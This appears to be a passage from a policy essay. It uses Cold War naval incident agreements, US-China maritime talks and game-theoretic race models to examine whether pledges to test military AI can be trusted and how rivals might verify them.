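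The United States proposed talks in 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions to negotiate the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which Smith, in *Incidents‐at‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, puts down to practical discussion away from the political limelight. The main rules appear in Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*:

- Ships operating close together stay "well clear" of each other, and a ship that is watching the other side keeps far enough away to avoid a collision.
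- Crews do not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on another ship's bridge.
- Pilots approach ships and aircraft with caution and do not perform aerobatics over ships.
- Each side announces activities that could endanger ships or aircraft, normally three to five days ahead.

The agreement does not define "well clear". Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance and the Americans refused, which left the term about as vague as "appropriate" in a promise of appropriate testing. The vagueness did less harm at sea than it would in testing, because both crews were present at every encounter. If a destroyer cut across another ship's bow, officers on both sides knew roughly how close it had come, and their admirals could argue about whether that was too close. When a ministry decides that four months of trials is appropriate, no foreign official knows what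 happened during the trials.

The two navies also sent each other complaints through naval attachés, the officers posted to their embassies, and their delegations met every year to review the agreement. The first review led to a 1973 protocol that banned mock attacks on the other side's non-military ships, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) and the Federation of American Scientists.

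The reviews continued even when US-Soviet relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the USS Harlan County was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The United States claimed that Soviet ships and aircraft broke the rules six times in eight days, and two more incidents followed. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022), the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review, but the Americans went to Moscow for it and raised their complaints there.

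In 1988 two American warships sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert a right to pass without permission, and Soviet warships deliberately bumped them. The agreement had not prevented the incident, but Griffiths reports that admirals discussed it with remarkable openness at the annual meeting four months later and made recommendations to their governments. In September 1989 the two countries issued a joint statement that warships have this right.

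A captain who keeps his distance protects his own crew, whatever the other navy does. He may lose a good view of the other side's exercise, but that is a small loss compared with letting a rival field a weapon nine months earlier. The Soviet navy also gained prestige because the agreement treated it as the equal of the American navy, when outsiders had thought of the Soviet Union as a land power. Both countries also wanted their ships to move freely around the world, which Pedrozo considers a main reason the agreement worked.

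### How much the 1972 agreement reduced incidents

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. He takes the figures from an earlier article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and does not explain who counted the incidents or what qualified as one. The Naval Historical Foundation also reports a substantial drop over the first decade.

Some of this drop would probably have happened anyway. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* reports that the historian David Winkler blamed the earlier incidents on the Soviet naval build-up, American involvement in Vietnam and the resulting closeness of the two fleets. American forces left Vietnam in 1973, and relations between Washington and Moscow were improving. Griffiths adds that many young Soviet captains in the 1960s had little experience handling ships at close quarters, and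 they presumably improved. New international rules for preventing collisions do not explain the early drop, because they took effect only in 1977.

The best evidence for the agreement comes from the Yom Kippur War in autumn 1973, when the two countries sent nearly 150 warships to the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides. The fleets were close together and political tension was high, yet Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them. He gives the agreement part of the credit, which seems fair, though nobody can say how much of the fall from 100 to 40 it caused.

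### The 1998 talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in Beijing in January 1998. It provides for meetings but does not list manoeuvres that captains must avoid. The two sides settle disagreements about it "by consultation", and either can leave on three months' notice (text published by the Federation of American Scientists, 1998). At these meetings, officers from both countries discuss recent encounters and try to agree on how to avoid unsafe ones. In 2015, for example, they met for four days at an American air base in Hawaii (U.S. Pacific Air Forces, *U.S., China Conclude Bilateral Maritime Talks*, 2015).

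The first serious failure came in April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days after an emergency landing. Griffiths argues that an agreement more like the 1972 US-Soviet agreement would have given the pilots radio frequencies and codes for communicating. Instead, the Chinese pilot made hand signals that the Americans did not understand. The two sides held special talks about the collision in Guam that September and in Beijing in December, according to Pedrozo, who worked on the 1998 agreement and advised on investigations under it. Griffiths nonetheless writes that they had no forum for establishing candidly what had happened, and the talks did not produce the frank exchange between professionals that he admires in the Soviet case.

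American and Chinese crews could see each other as well as American and Soviet crews could, but their governments disagree about what is allowed, which better explains the weaker results. The United States holds that its ships and aircraft may gather intelligence in another country's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from that country's coast. China regards this as a hostile act. The two sides can therefore agree on every movement in a video of an encounter and still disagree about who was at fault.

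Either side can easily comply with the 1998 US-China agreement even if the other doesn't, since it requires little more than attending meetings. A military that attends can explain its own conduct and hear complaints, whether or not the other side changes anything. But this also means that either side can show displeasure by cancelling a meeting while giving up little. Critics cited in Nghiên cứu Biển Đông's *US-China Maritime Military Consultative Agreement (MMCA) 2024* point out that the talks depend on political conditions and have been suspended before.

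Pedrozo wrote that by 2012 Chinese military pilots were intercepting American aircraft much more safely, and confrontations between the two navies had become much less common. The talks may have helped, or China may have become more cautious after the pilot's death in 2001 even without them. Meanwhile, Chinese patrol vessels, cargo ships and fishing trawlers took over most of the harassment. In 2009 two cargo ships stopped in front of the surveillance ship USNS Impeccable and forced it to make an emergency stop. An agreement between navies does not cover cargo ships, and promises about AI have a similar weakness, because a ministry can sometimes avoid a strict review by classifying a weapon as an aid to its operator.

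Pedrozo opposed replacing the talks with a copy of the 1972 agreement. He thought a copy would flatter the Chinese navy, give China a chance to demand limits on surveillance, and duplicate collision rules that already applied to everyone. The two militaries have since had more to discuss in the talks. In November 2024 they reviewed how both sides were following the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports that a working group met in Hawaii in May 2026.

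Some researchers see this persistence as a good sign for AI. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use the 1998 agreement as the model for a standing body that would define AI incidents, exchange information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. Their claim about sustaining a dialogue is reasonable, but the 2001 collision shows that a dialogue can exist without preventing the accidents it is meant to address.

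### What the Cold War does and does not teach about AI

Lonergan argued in November 2026 that the Cold War offers some insight into whether confidence-building measures on AI will work between the United States and China, but that the political setting and the technology also bring new difficulties and opportunities. Such measures are meant to make a rival more transparent, and she does not expect them to change the balance of AI power between the two countries.

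In her account, both governments face a trade-off. They see AI as a source of military advantage, and China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing "the commanding heights" of science and technology. But both also worry about AI in nuclear decisions, and China worries that AI could threaten the ruling party's hold on power. This might give Beijing its own reasons to keep some systems under tight control, whatever Washington does, although the party's concern about chatbots may not extend to badly tested drones.

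The political setting is less favourable than it was in 1972. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that American and Soviet leaders made their agreements while relations were improving, when their forces were in rough balance and met around the world. Most of the worrying encounters between American and Chinese forces happen near China, so rules about them restrict the United States more. Location matters less for testing, because a promise to test a vehicle-finding system in snow would take both armies some time to fulfil, wherever their forces meet.

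In *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, Zhou, the retired Chinese colonel who has called on the two countries to lead in writing the rules, stresses that the old confidence-building measures were verifiable. He wants similar measures for AI. "Verifiable" describes the 1972 agreement well, but not the first article of the 1971 agreement, which more closely resembles a promise to test.

### Why a skipped test is harder to see than a ship

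Cold War governments could sometimes detect each other's secret activities. The Modern War Institute article *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters after the first Soviet nuclear test. It contrasts this with AI, where a rival's progress is hard to gauge. Skipped tests are even harder to detect, because the evidence would be missing entries in records that outsiders cannot read.

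A failure in the field is weak evidence of poor testing. Suppose a fully tested drone strays across a border once in 1,000 flights and a rushed one three times. A rival watches 300 flights and sees one crossing. The chance of exactly one crossing is about 22 percent if the army tested fully and 37 percent if it rushed. A rival who had thought both equally likely should now put the chance that the army rushed at about 62 percent. That is hardly enough to support an accusation, even after watching hundreds of flights.

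Reviewing an accident would also be more one-sided than it was for the navies. Both crews in a near-collision could describe what happened. If an American drone malfunctioned near China, only the Americans would have its software and test records, so Chinese officials would have to take much of the explanation on trust. Griffiths thinks such talks work best when officers lead the delegations and diplomats advise them. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 grew out of talks led by economic officials.

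Rivals could apply the lesson of 1972 by making promises about what AI-enabled machines do near each other's forces, instead of how each military tests them. Two navies could agree that their unmanned ships will stay well clear of crewed ones, and that a drone that loses contact with its operator will turn away from the other side's forces. Each navy could see whether the other's machines complied, and would have to test its own to be confident that they would. Godek and Elmgren's proposal to adapt the existing maritime talks to cover military AI in the physical world is compatible with this approach.

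Such rules would leave out much of military AI. Software that only draws boxes around vehicles on a screen never encounters a rival's ship, and neither does a program that detects missile launches. A rival would not see these systems' mistakes until somebody acted on one, so it would need a way to check the testing itself.

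## When a pledge can change a rival's behaviour, and whether testing can be checked from outside

Whether rivals need to check each other's testing depends on how much each side gains by rushing. If two armies would both test fully as long as each trusted the other to do the same, a credible promise may be enough. If each would rush even against a careful opponent, a promise changes nothing unless somebody can detect and punish a breach.

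### A model with two states

Suppose two rival states are developing vehicle-finding software, and each either tests it fully or cuts corners. Four quantities determine how well they do:

- g, the gain from fielding the software first;
- l, the loss from being second;
- a, the cost of a state's own accidents if it cuts corners;
- e, the harm a state suffers from its rival's accidents if the rival cuts corners.

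The table shows one state's score when a = 4, l = 6 and e = 2, for a larger and a smaller gain from being first. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for a real weapon.

| What happens | Score | If g = 5 | If g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this state cuts corners | g − a | 1 | −1 |
| Only the rival cuts corners | −l − e | −8 | −8 |
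| Both cut corners | −a − e | −6 | −6 |

If being first is worth 5, each state does better by cutting corners, whatever the other does. It scores 1 instead of 0 if its rival tests, and −6 instead of −8 if its rival cuts corners. Both therefore cut corners and score −6, although each would score 0 if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a pledge alone would not change either state's choice.

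A pledge can hold here only if a state caught breaking it faces a penalty. A state that breaks its promise while its rival keeps it gains g − a, which is 1, so the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must exceed 1. If the penalty is 4, perhaps because allies stop sharing technology, the chance of detection must be above 25 percent. If the penalty is 1.5, the chance must be above 67 percent. If the penalty is less than 1, no amount of checking will make the pledge hold.

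A state that expects its rival to cheat has more reason to cheat, because it would otherwise suffer the loss from being second. Its gain from cheating is then l − a, or 2. An expected penalty between 1 and 2 is therefore enough to sustain the pledge only if each state thinks the other is likely enough to test. With an expected penalty of 1.5, a state tests if it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to test. With one above 2, it tests whatever it expects its rival to do. These figures assume that a state faces the same penalty for cheating even if its rival cheated too. Other governments would probably be more forgiving in that case, which would make the pledge more fragile.

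If being first is worth only 3, a state that rushes alone scores −1, so neither state wants to rush while the other tests. But if both rush, neither gains by switching to testing, because its score would fall from −6 to −8. Each state's best choice now depends on what it expects its rival to do. If q is the probability that the rival tests, testing scores −8(1 − q) on average and rushing scores −q − 6(1 − q). Testing is at least as good when q is 2/3 or more. A state that put the probability at 60 percent would rush, but reassurance that raised its estimate to 70 percent would lead it to test.

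A signature provides that reassurance only if careful states are more likely to sign than careless ones. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its rival will test, and that a state planning to test would sign 90 percent of the time. If a state planning to rush would sign 60 percent of the time, the rival's signature raises the government's estimate to 69 percent, just enough to keep it from rushing. If a state planning to rush would sign 80 percent of the time, the estimate rises only to 63 percent, and the government still rushes.

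The harm from the rival's accidents, e, does not affect either state's choice, because a state suffers it whether or not it tests its own software. Fear of a rival's accidents is therefore a reason to want an agreement but not, in this model, a reason to test. If the harm from a state's own accidents, a, rose above 6, each state would test whatever the other did.

In the model, one impatient government can also undo a pledge. If one state values being first at 5 and the other at 3, the state with the higher value always rushes, and the other, knowing this, rushes too. These values can change with the government in power, so a pledge that needs no enforcement under one president may need a good deal under the next.

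*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on competition to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), includes a similar table and warns readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order. The same caution applies here. The order of the scores determines whether trust can help at all, but the two-thirds threshold depends on their exact sizes, so it is not an estimate of how much trust Washington and Beijing need. The paper also disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that its advocates may overestimate the benefits.

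### What rivals know about each other

Published models add more rivals, degrees of safety and repeated decisions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster.

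Their most surprising result is that the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about each other's capability or their own. In one case, two teams each regard the other's victory as being as bad as a disaster, and capability can vary by up to twice as much as a team can gain by dropping every precaution. Their formulas then give no risk of disaster if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if both capabilities are known to both teams, because a leader that sees a close rival has a strong reason to skimp on precautions. More hostility also raises the risk, and more teams usually do. Adding a third team raises the risk from zero to 33 percent when nobody knows any team's capability.

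This result counts against openness about military AI only if the tiniest lead decides the race. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) model races in which luck also plays a part. They find that openness about capability is then often safer than secrecy, because rivals that discover they are far apart in capability compete less. The race to field a vehicle finder is probably of this kind, since the army that comes second can still use its software. But they also find that the danger generally grows when the loser's system can cause a disaster too, as it could if both armies fielded vehicle finders.

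Both models concern knowledge of capability, not knowledge of testing. An army could show that its trials lasted a year without showing how many trucks its software finds. But if a check on testing also revealed that the two armies were nearly equal in capability, it might add to the pressure to cut corners that it was meant to relieve.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that each choose, in every round, whether to deploy a technology or hold back and perhaps learn more about it. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's odds of winning but raises the danger of a disaster that would hurt both sides. If hostility is high, the state that is behind cuts corners when it is close enough to have a decent chance of winning. It becomes more careful if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance at less risk. A state that is hopelessly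 behind waits. A testing pledge would therefore be hardest to keep for a state that is a close second, and American and Chinese planners may each see their own side that way for some kinds of weapon.

Making a technology safer can raise the overall risk in their model. In one example with fairly low hostility, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Above about 20 percent, both can hold back while one is ahead, and the overall risk is lower. Safer technology can also leave both states worse off in the two-state model. Suppose better engineering halves the harm from accidents, so a falls to 2 and e to 1, while being first is still worth 3. Each state then does better by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, and both end up with −3. Before the improvement, they could both have tested and scored 0.

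In the model of Stafford and colleagues, reducing hostility never raises the risk. In the two-state model, hostility mostly affects l, the loss from being second. If l fell from 6 to 5 with g at 3, a state would need only a 50 percent chance that its rival was testing, instead of 67 percent, to test as well. Better relations could therefore achieve part of what a testing pledge is meant to achieve, even if the talks that produced them never mentioned testing.

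### How quickly a rival finds out

If a breach is discovered only after two years, the party that cheated has already gained a head start. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the leading firm gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would ruin both becomes possible. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, each has a reason to hold back even if the other does not, and shared restraint can last. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can last.

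Now suppose each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay. At some moderate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if the delay is short, because a longer one lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival responds. If the danger is high enough, restraint can last whatever the delay. The economists wrote about companies but think their results might apply to the United States and China.

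*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that players in a race to artificial general intelligence may deploy early no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. The two papers disagree about whether a big enough danger restrains a race, but this hardly matters for the vehicle finder. Its mistakes mostly harm people other than the officials who decide when to field it, so it probably belongs at the low-danger end, where even the more hopeful model predicts racing. A nuclear warning system is a better candidate for restraint, because its failure could destroy both countries.

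Faster detection can also make a race harder to stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, each firm can permanently stop developing but suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If trust is high, two firms that are willing to stop very probably will. In between, either outcome is possible, and faster detection may at first make stopping harder, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second. Stopping at once becomes the better choice only when detection is faster still. Two defence ministries could get stuck in the same way if each refused to restore its full test programme until it had seen the other do so. Agreeing on a common starting date would reduce the temptation to wait.

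These models assume that governments calculate well, but people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the chance of a setback at the end. Raising the maximum chance of that setback from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often volunteers chose the unsafe option. Their general willingness to take risks did not predict how often they chose it either.

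Volunteers were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns after finding nothing in their planned comparisons, so the patterns need to be replicated. If replications confirm them, information about a rival's conduct could matter more than warnings about accidents. But the volunteers saw what their opponent had just done, and an army has to guess what its rival is doing.

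### Voluntary pledges with penalties

A pledge that carries a penalty can work without a world government to impose it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) simulates a population of developers who copy whichever strategies succeed. Before each race, two developers may promise each other to follow safety precautions. If both promise and one cheats, the other can punish it by slowing it down, though this also slows the punisher. Developers who make no promise can take risks without punishment.

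In the main example, unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development. When the risk of disaster is below about 33 percent, everyone does better by taking the risk. Above about 78 percent, developers learn to be careful without any pledge. In between, they would all do better if everyone were careful, but without a pledge or a penalty most of them rush. Voluntary pledges backed by effective punishment make safe development much more common in this middle range. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers survive by promising safety and ignoring it.

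Pledges on military AI lack several features that make this work. A developer in the simulation is bound only if its opponent also promises, whereas a government that endorses the Political Declaration accepts its measures whether or not its rival does. Every victim in the simulation also knows that its opponent cheated, so Han and colleagues leave out the hardest part of the problem for armies, which is detecting the cheating. Governments may also have few suitable punishments available. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips for other reasons, so it cannot easily threaten the same restriction as a penalty for poor testing. It could offer to relax the restriction in return for checks on China's testing, but American officials would have to value that testing more than their lead in chips.

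### Whether agreements change conduct or record it

Some scholars argue that states generally comply with international agreements, that punishment has little to do with it, and that most breaches come from vague wording, a lack of capacity or changed circumstances. They recommend openness, technical help and better ways to settle disputes. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good but doubt that this shows punishment is unnecessary. States may comply because their treaties require little of them, just as a school orchestra may make no more mistakes after its rehearsals are cut if it switches to easier music.

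They measure an agreement's difficulty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States have a stronger incentive to cheat on deeper agreements, so those agreements need stronger enforcement. In a worked example, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100 percent. Each needs to threaten only two periods of retaliation to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even a threat to retaliate forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

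Arms control treaties have varied in how much they required of governments. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing level and left both sides free to improve their weapons in other ways. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and governments cheated. Japan's cruiser Atago was 20 percent bigger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers came to nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. The United States missed most of Japan's violations and did little about some it knew of, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

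The agreements that removed medium-range missiles from Europe and cut strategic warheads are counterexamples. They were deep, and Downs and colleagues concede that they seemed to need little enforcement. But Downs and colleagues suspect the agreements were less deep than they looked, because the collapsing Soviet system might have reduced its forces anyway. That may be right, but it is hard to test because nobody can observe what Moscow would have done without the agreements.

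By this measure, the Political Declaration was shallow for the United States in 2023, because American policy already required most of it. It has since become deeper, though its text has not changed, because the Pentagon now wants to field AI faster. The pledge to test rigorously, which once described American practice, may now constrain it, and nobody has arranged to enforce that pledge. For a state with no testing policy of its own, the Declaration was deeper from the start. If such a state falls short, it may well be because it lacks trained testers, in which case help would do more good than punishment.

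The legal scholar Kal Raustiala separates an agreement's legal force from how much change it demands and from whether it sets up any review. Some agreements demand deep changes in policy, while others ratify the status quo. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents is binding but asks for very little, whereas a non-binding political commitment could in principle ask for a year of trials with published results.

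Legal force still affects whether others believe a promise. According to *Design of International Agreements*, a government makes a weaker commitment when it chooses soft law, an agreement without full legal force, over a treaty. Leaving out monitoring and dispute settlement weakens the commitment further, because both help to identify and publicise violations. In the two-state model, giving up legal force probably reduces what a state loses if it is caught breaking its promise, and giving up monitoring reduces the chance that it is caught. The Declaration and the REAIM documents give up both legal force and monitoring.

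### What an outsider could check

Recent work on checking AI agreements mostly concerns the largest AI models, not military test programmes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, starts from the concern that states may refuse to limit themselves if they cannot trust their rivals to do the same. Testing pledges face the same problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a determined state might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. An army is unlikely to spend that much to hide a shortened trial of one drone system, but it wouldn't need to, because skipped tests leave nothing to find and so are easier to hide than a large data centre.

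An outsider would have to rely on indirect evidence, of which there are at least six kinds:

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it exposes | How a state could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published test procedures | The state has a standard that its own testers can cite | Very little | Publish the rules and waive them in secret |
| Budgets and staff of test offices | The state has the capacity to test | Spending priorities, perhaps the scale of secret programmes | Label other work as testing |
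| Incident reports | The state notices some failures and admits them | Weaknesses that an enemy could exploit | Report minor failures and leave out serious ones |
| Observed trials | One version worked under the conditions shown | The system's performance and its limits | Prepare a special version or choose easy conditions |
| Joint testing among allies | Allies have seen the methods and some results | Designs and data, though only to friends | Agree to vouch for one another |
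| Sealed test records | A record existed by a certain date and has not changed since | Almost nothing until somebody opens it | Seal invented results |

Procedures and budgets show what testing a state could do, but they don't show how it tested the vehicle finder. They are more useful for spotting a state that is cutting back on testing. For example, anyone could read about the cuts to the Pentagon's test office. An outsider could also compare the number of testers with the number of new AI systems. If an army buys four times as many systems but keeps the same number of testers, each system probably gets less attention, unless better tools make up the difference. This kind of evidence might raise a rival's estimate from 60 to 70 percent, which is enough when g is 3. It would rarely catch a cheat, so it does little when g is 5.

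Incident reports are easy to misread. An army that reports 12 serious errors in a year may be testing harder than one that reports none. If a rival took the higher number as evidence of less safe systems, both armies would have a reason to stop reporting errors. It would be better to check whether each report names a cause, the software version at fault and the test that the army added afterwards. An army can invent those details, but it then has to keep its later reports consistent with them.

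Observed trials offer more direct proof, but they can also reveal more about the software's weaknesses. If the hosts place the trucks, they can choose spots where the software works well. Letting visiting officers place them proves more, but also shows the visitors how to hide trucks. The hosts could reduce this problem by testing for mistakes instead of military performance. Visitors might park 50 ambulances around a range and see whether the software marks any as targets. If it marks none, they can be 95 percent confident that it would mark fewer than about 6 percent of ambulances in those conditions. They would learn little about how it finds a camouflaged truck. They would also not know whether the army fields the same software or how long the army had tested it.

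Allies can check each other's testing more closely, because they already share some secrets and may have to fight beside each other's machines. One ally could supply test footage that the other's developers have never seen, which would be a much better test than a demonstration. A rival has less reason to trust the results, because it may suspect that the allies are covering for each other. But a secret is harder to keep when officials in several countries know it. If the rivals could agree on a country they both trusted, it could join the tests and report only whether they took place.

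A sealed record lets an army keep its test files secret now and prove later that it hasn't altered them. Every week, the army runs the files through a standard mathematical function that produces a short string of characters, called a fingerprint, which it publishes. If the files include some random data, outsiders cannot work out the results from the fingerprint. Changing a single number in the files would produce a different fingerprint. If the army later releases a week's files, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches the published one.

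Suppose an army claims a year of trials but stops after 17 weeks and publishes meaningless fingerprints for the other 35. Its rival may ask to open the records for any three weeks. The chance that all three come from the 17 real ones is about 3 percent, so the rival would expose the fraud about 97 times in 100. With g at 5, the pledge would then hold if the loss from being caught were slightly more than 1. Sealed records could also help after an accident. If a drone strayed over a border, its owner could open the relevant files to show that it had tested the drone's behaviour months before it had any reason to invent an excuse.

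A more careful cheat would invent plausible results every week and seal those. The rival could make this harder by asking for raw video and flight logs as well as scores, and by checking with satellites whether drones were over the test range on those days. But raw video reveals more than scores do, and the army could hide a missing test in any passage it blacks out for secrecy. The sealed files would also need to include a fingerprint of the software. Even then, the rival would have to examine a drone in service to confirm that the army had fielded that version, and few armies would allow that.

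*Verifying International Agreements on AI* stresses combining methods so that they cover each other's weaknesses. Budgets could show whether an army had enough staff for the trials in its sealed records, and an observed trial could show whether its software behaved as those records suggested. A state that faked its records would have to keep all of this consistent, which might cost nearly as much as real testing. That might not deter it, because a state that cuts corners mainly wants to save time, not money. If its rival opened the records only at the end of the year, the software could already have been in the field for eight months.
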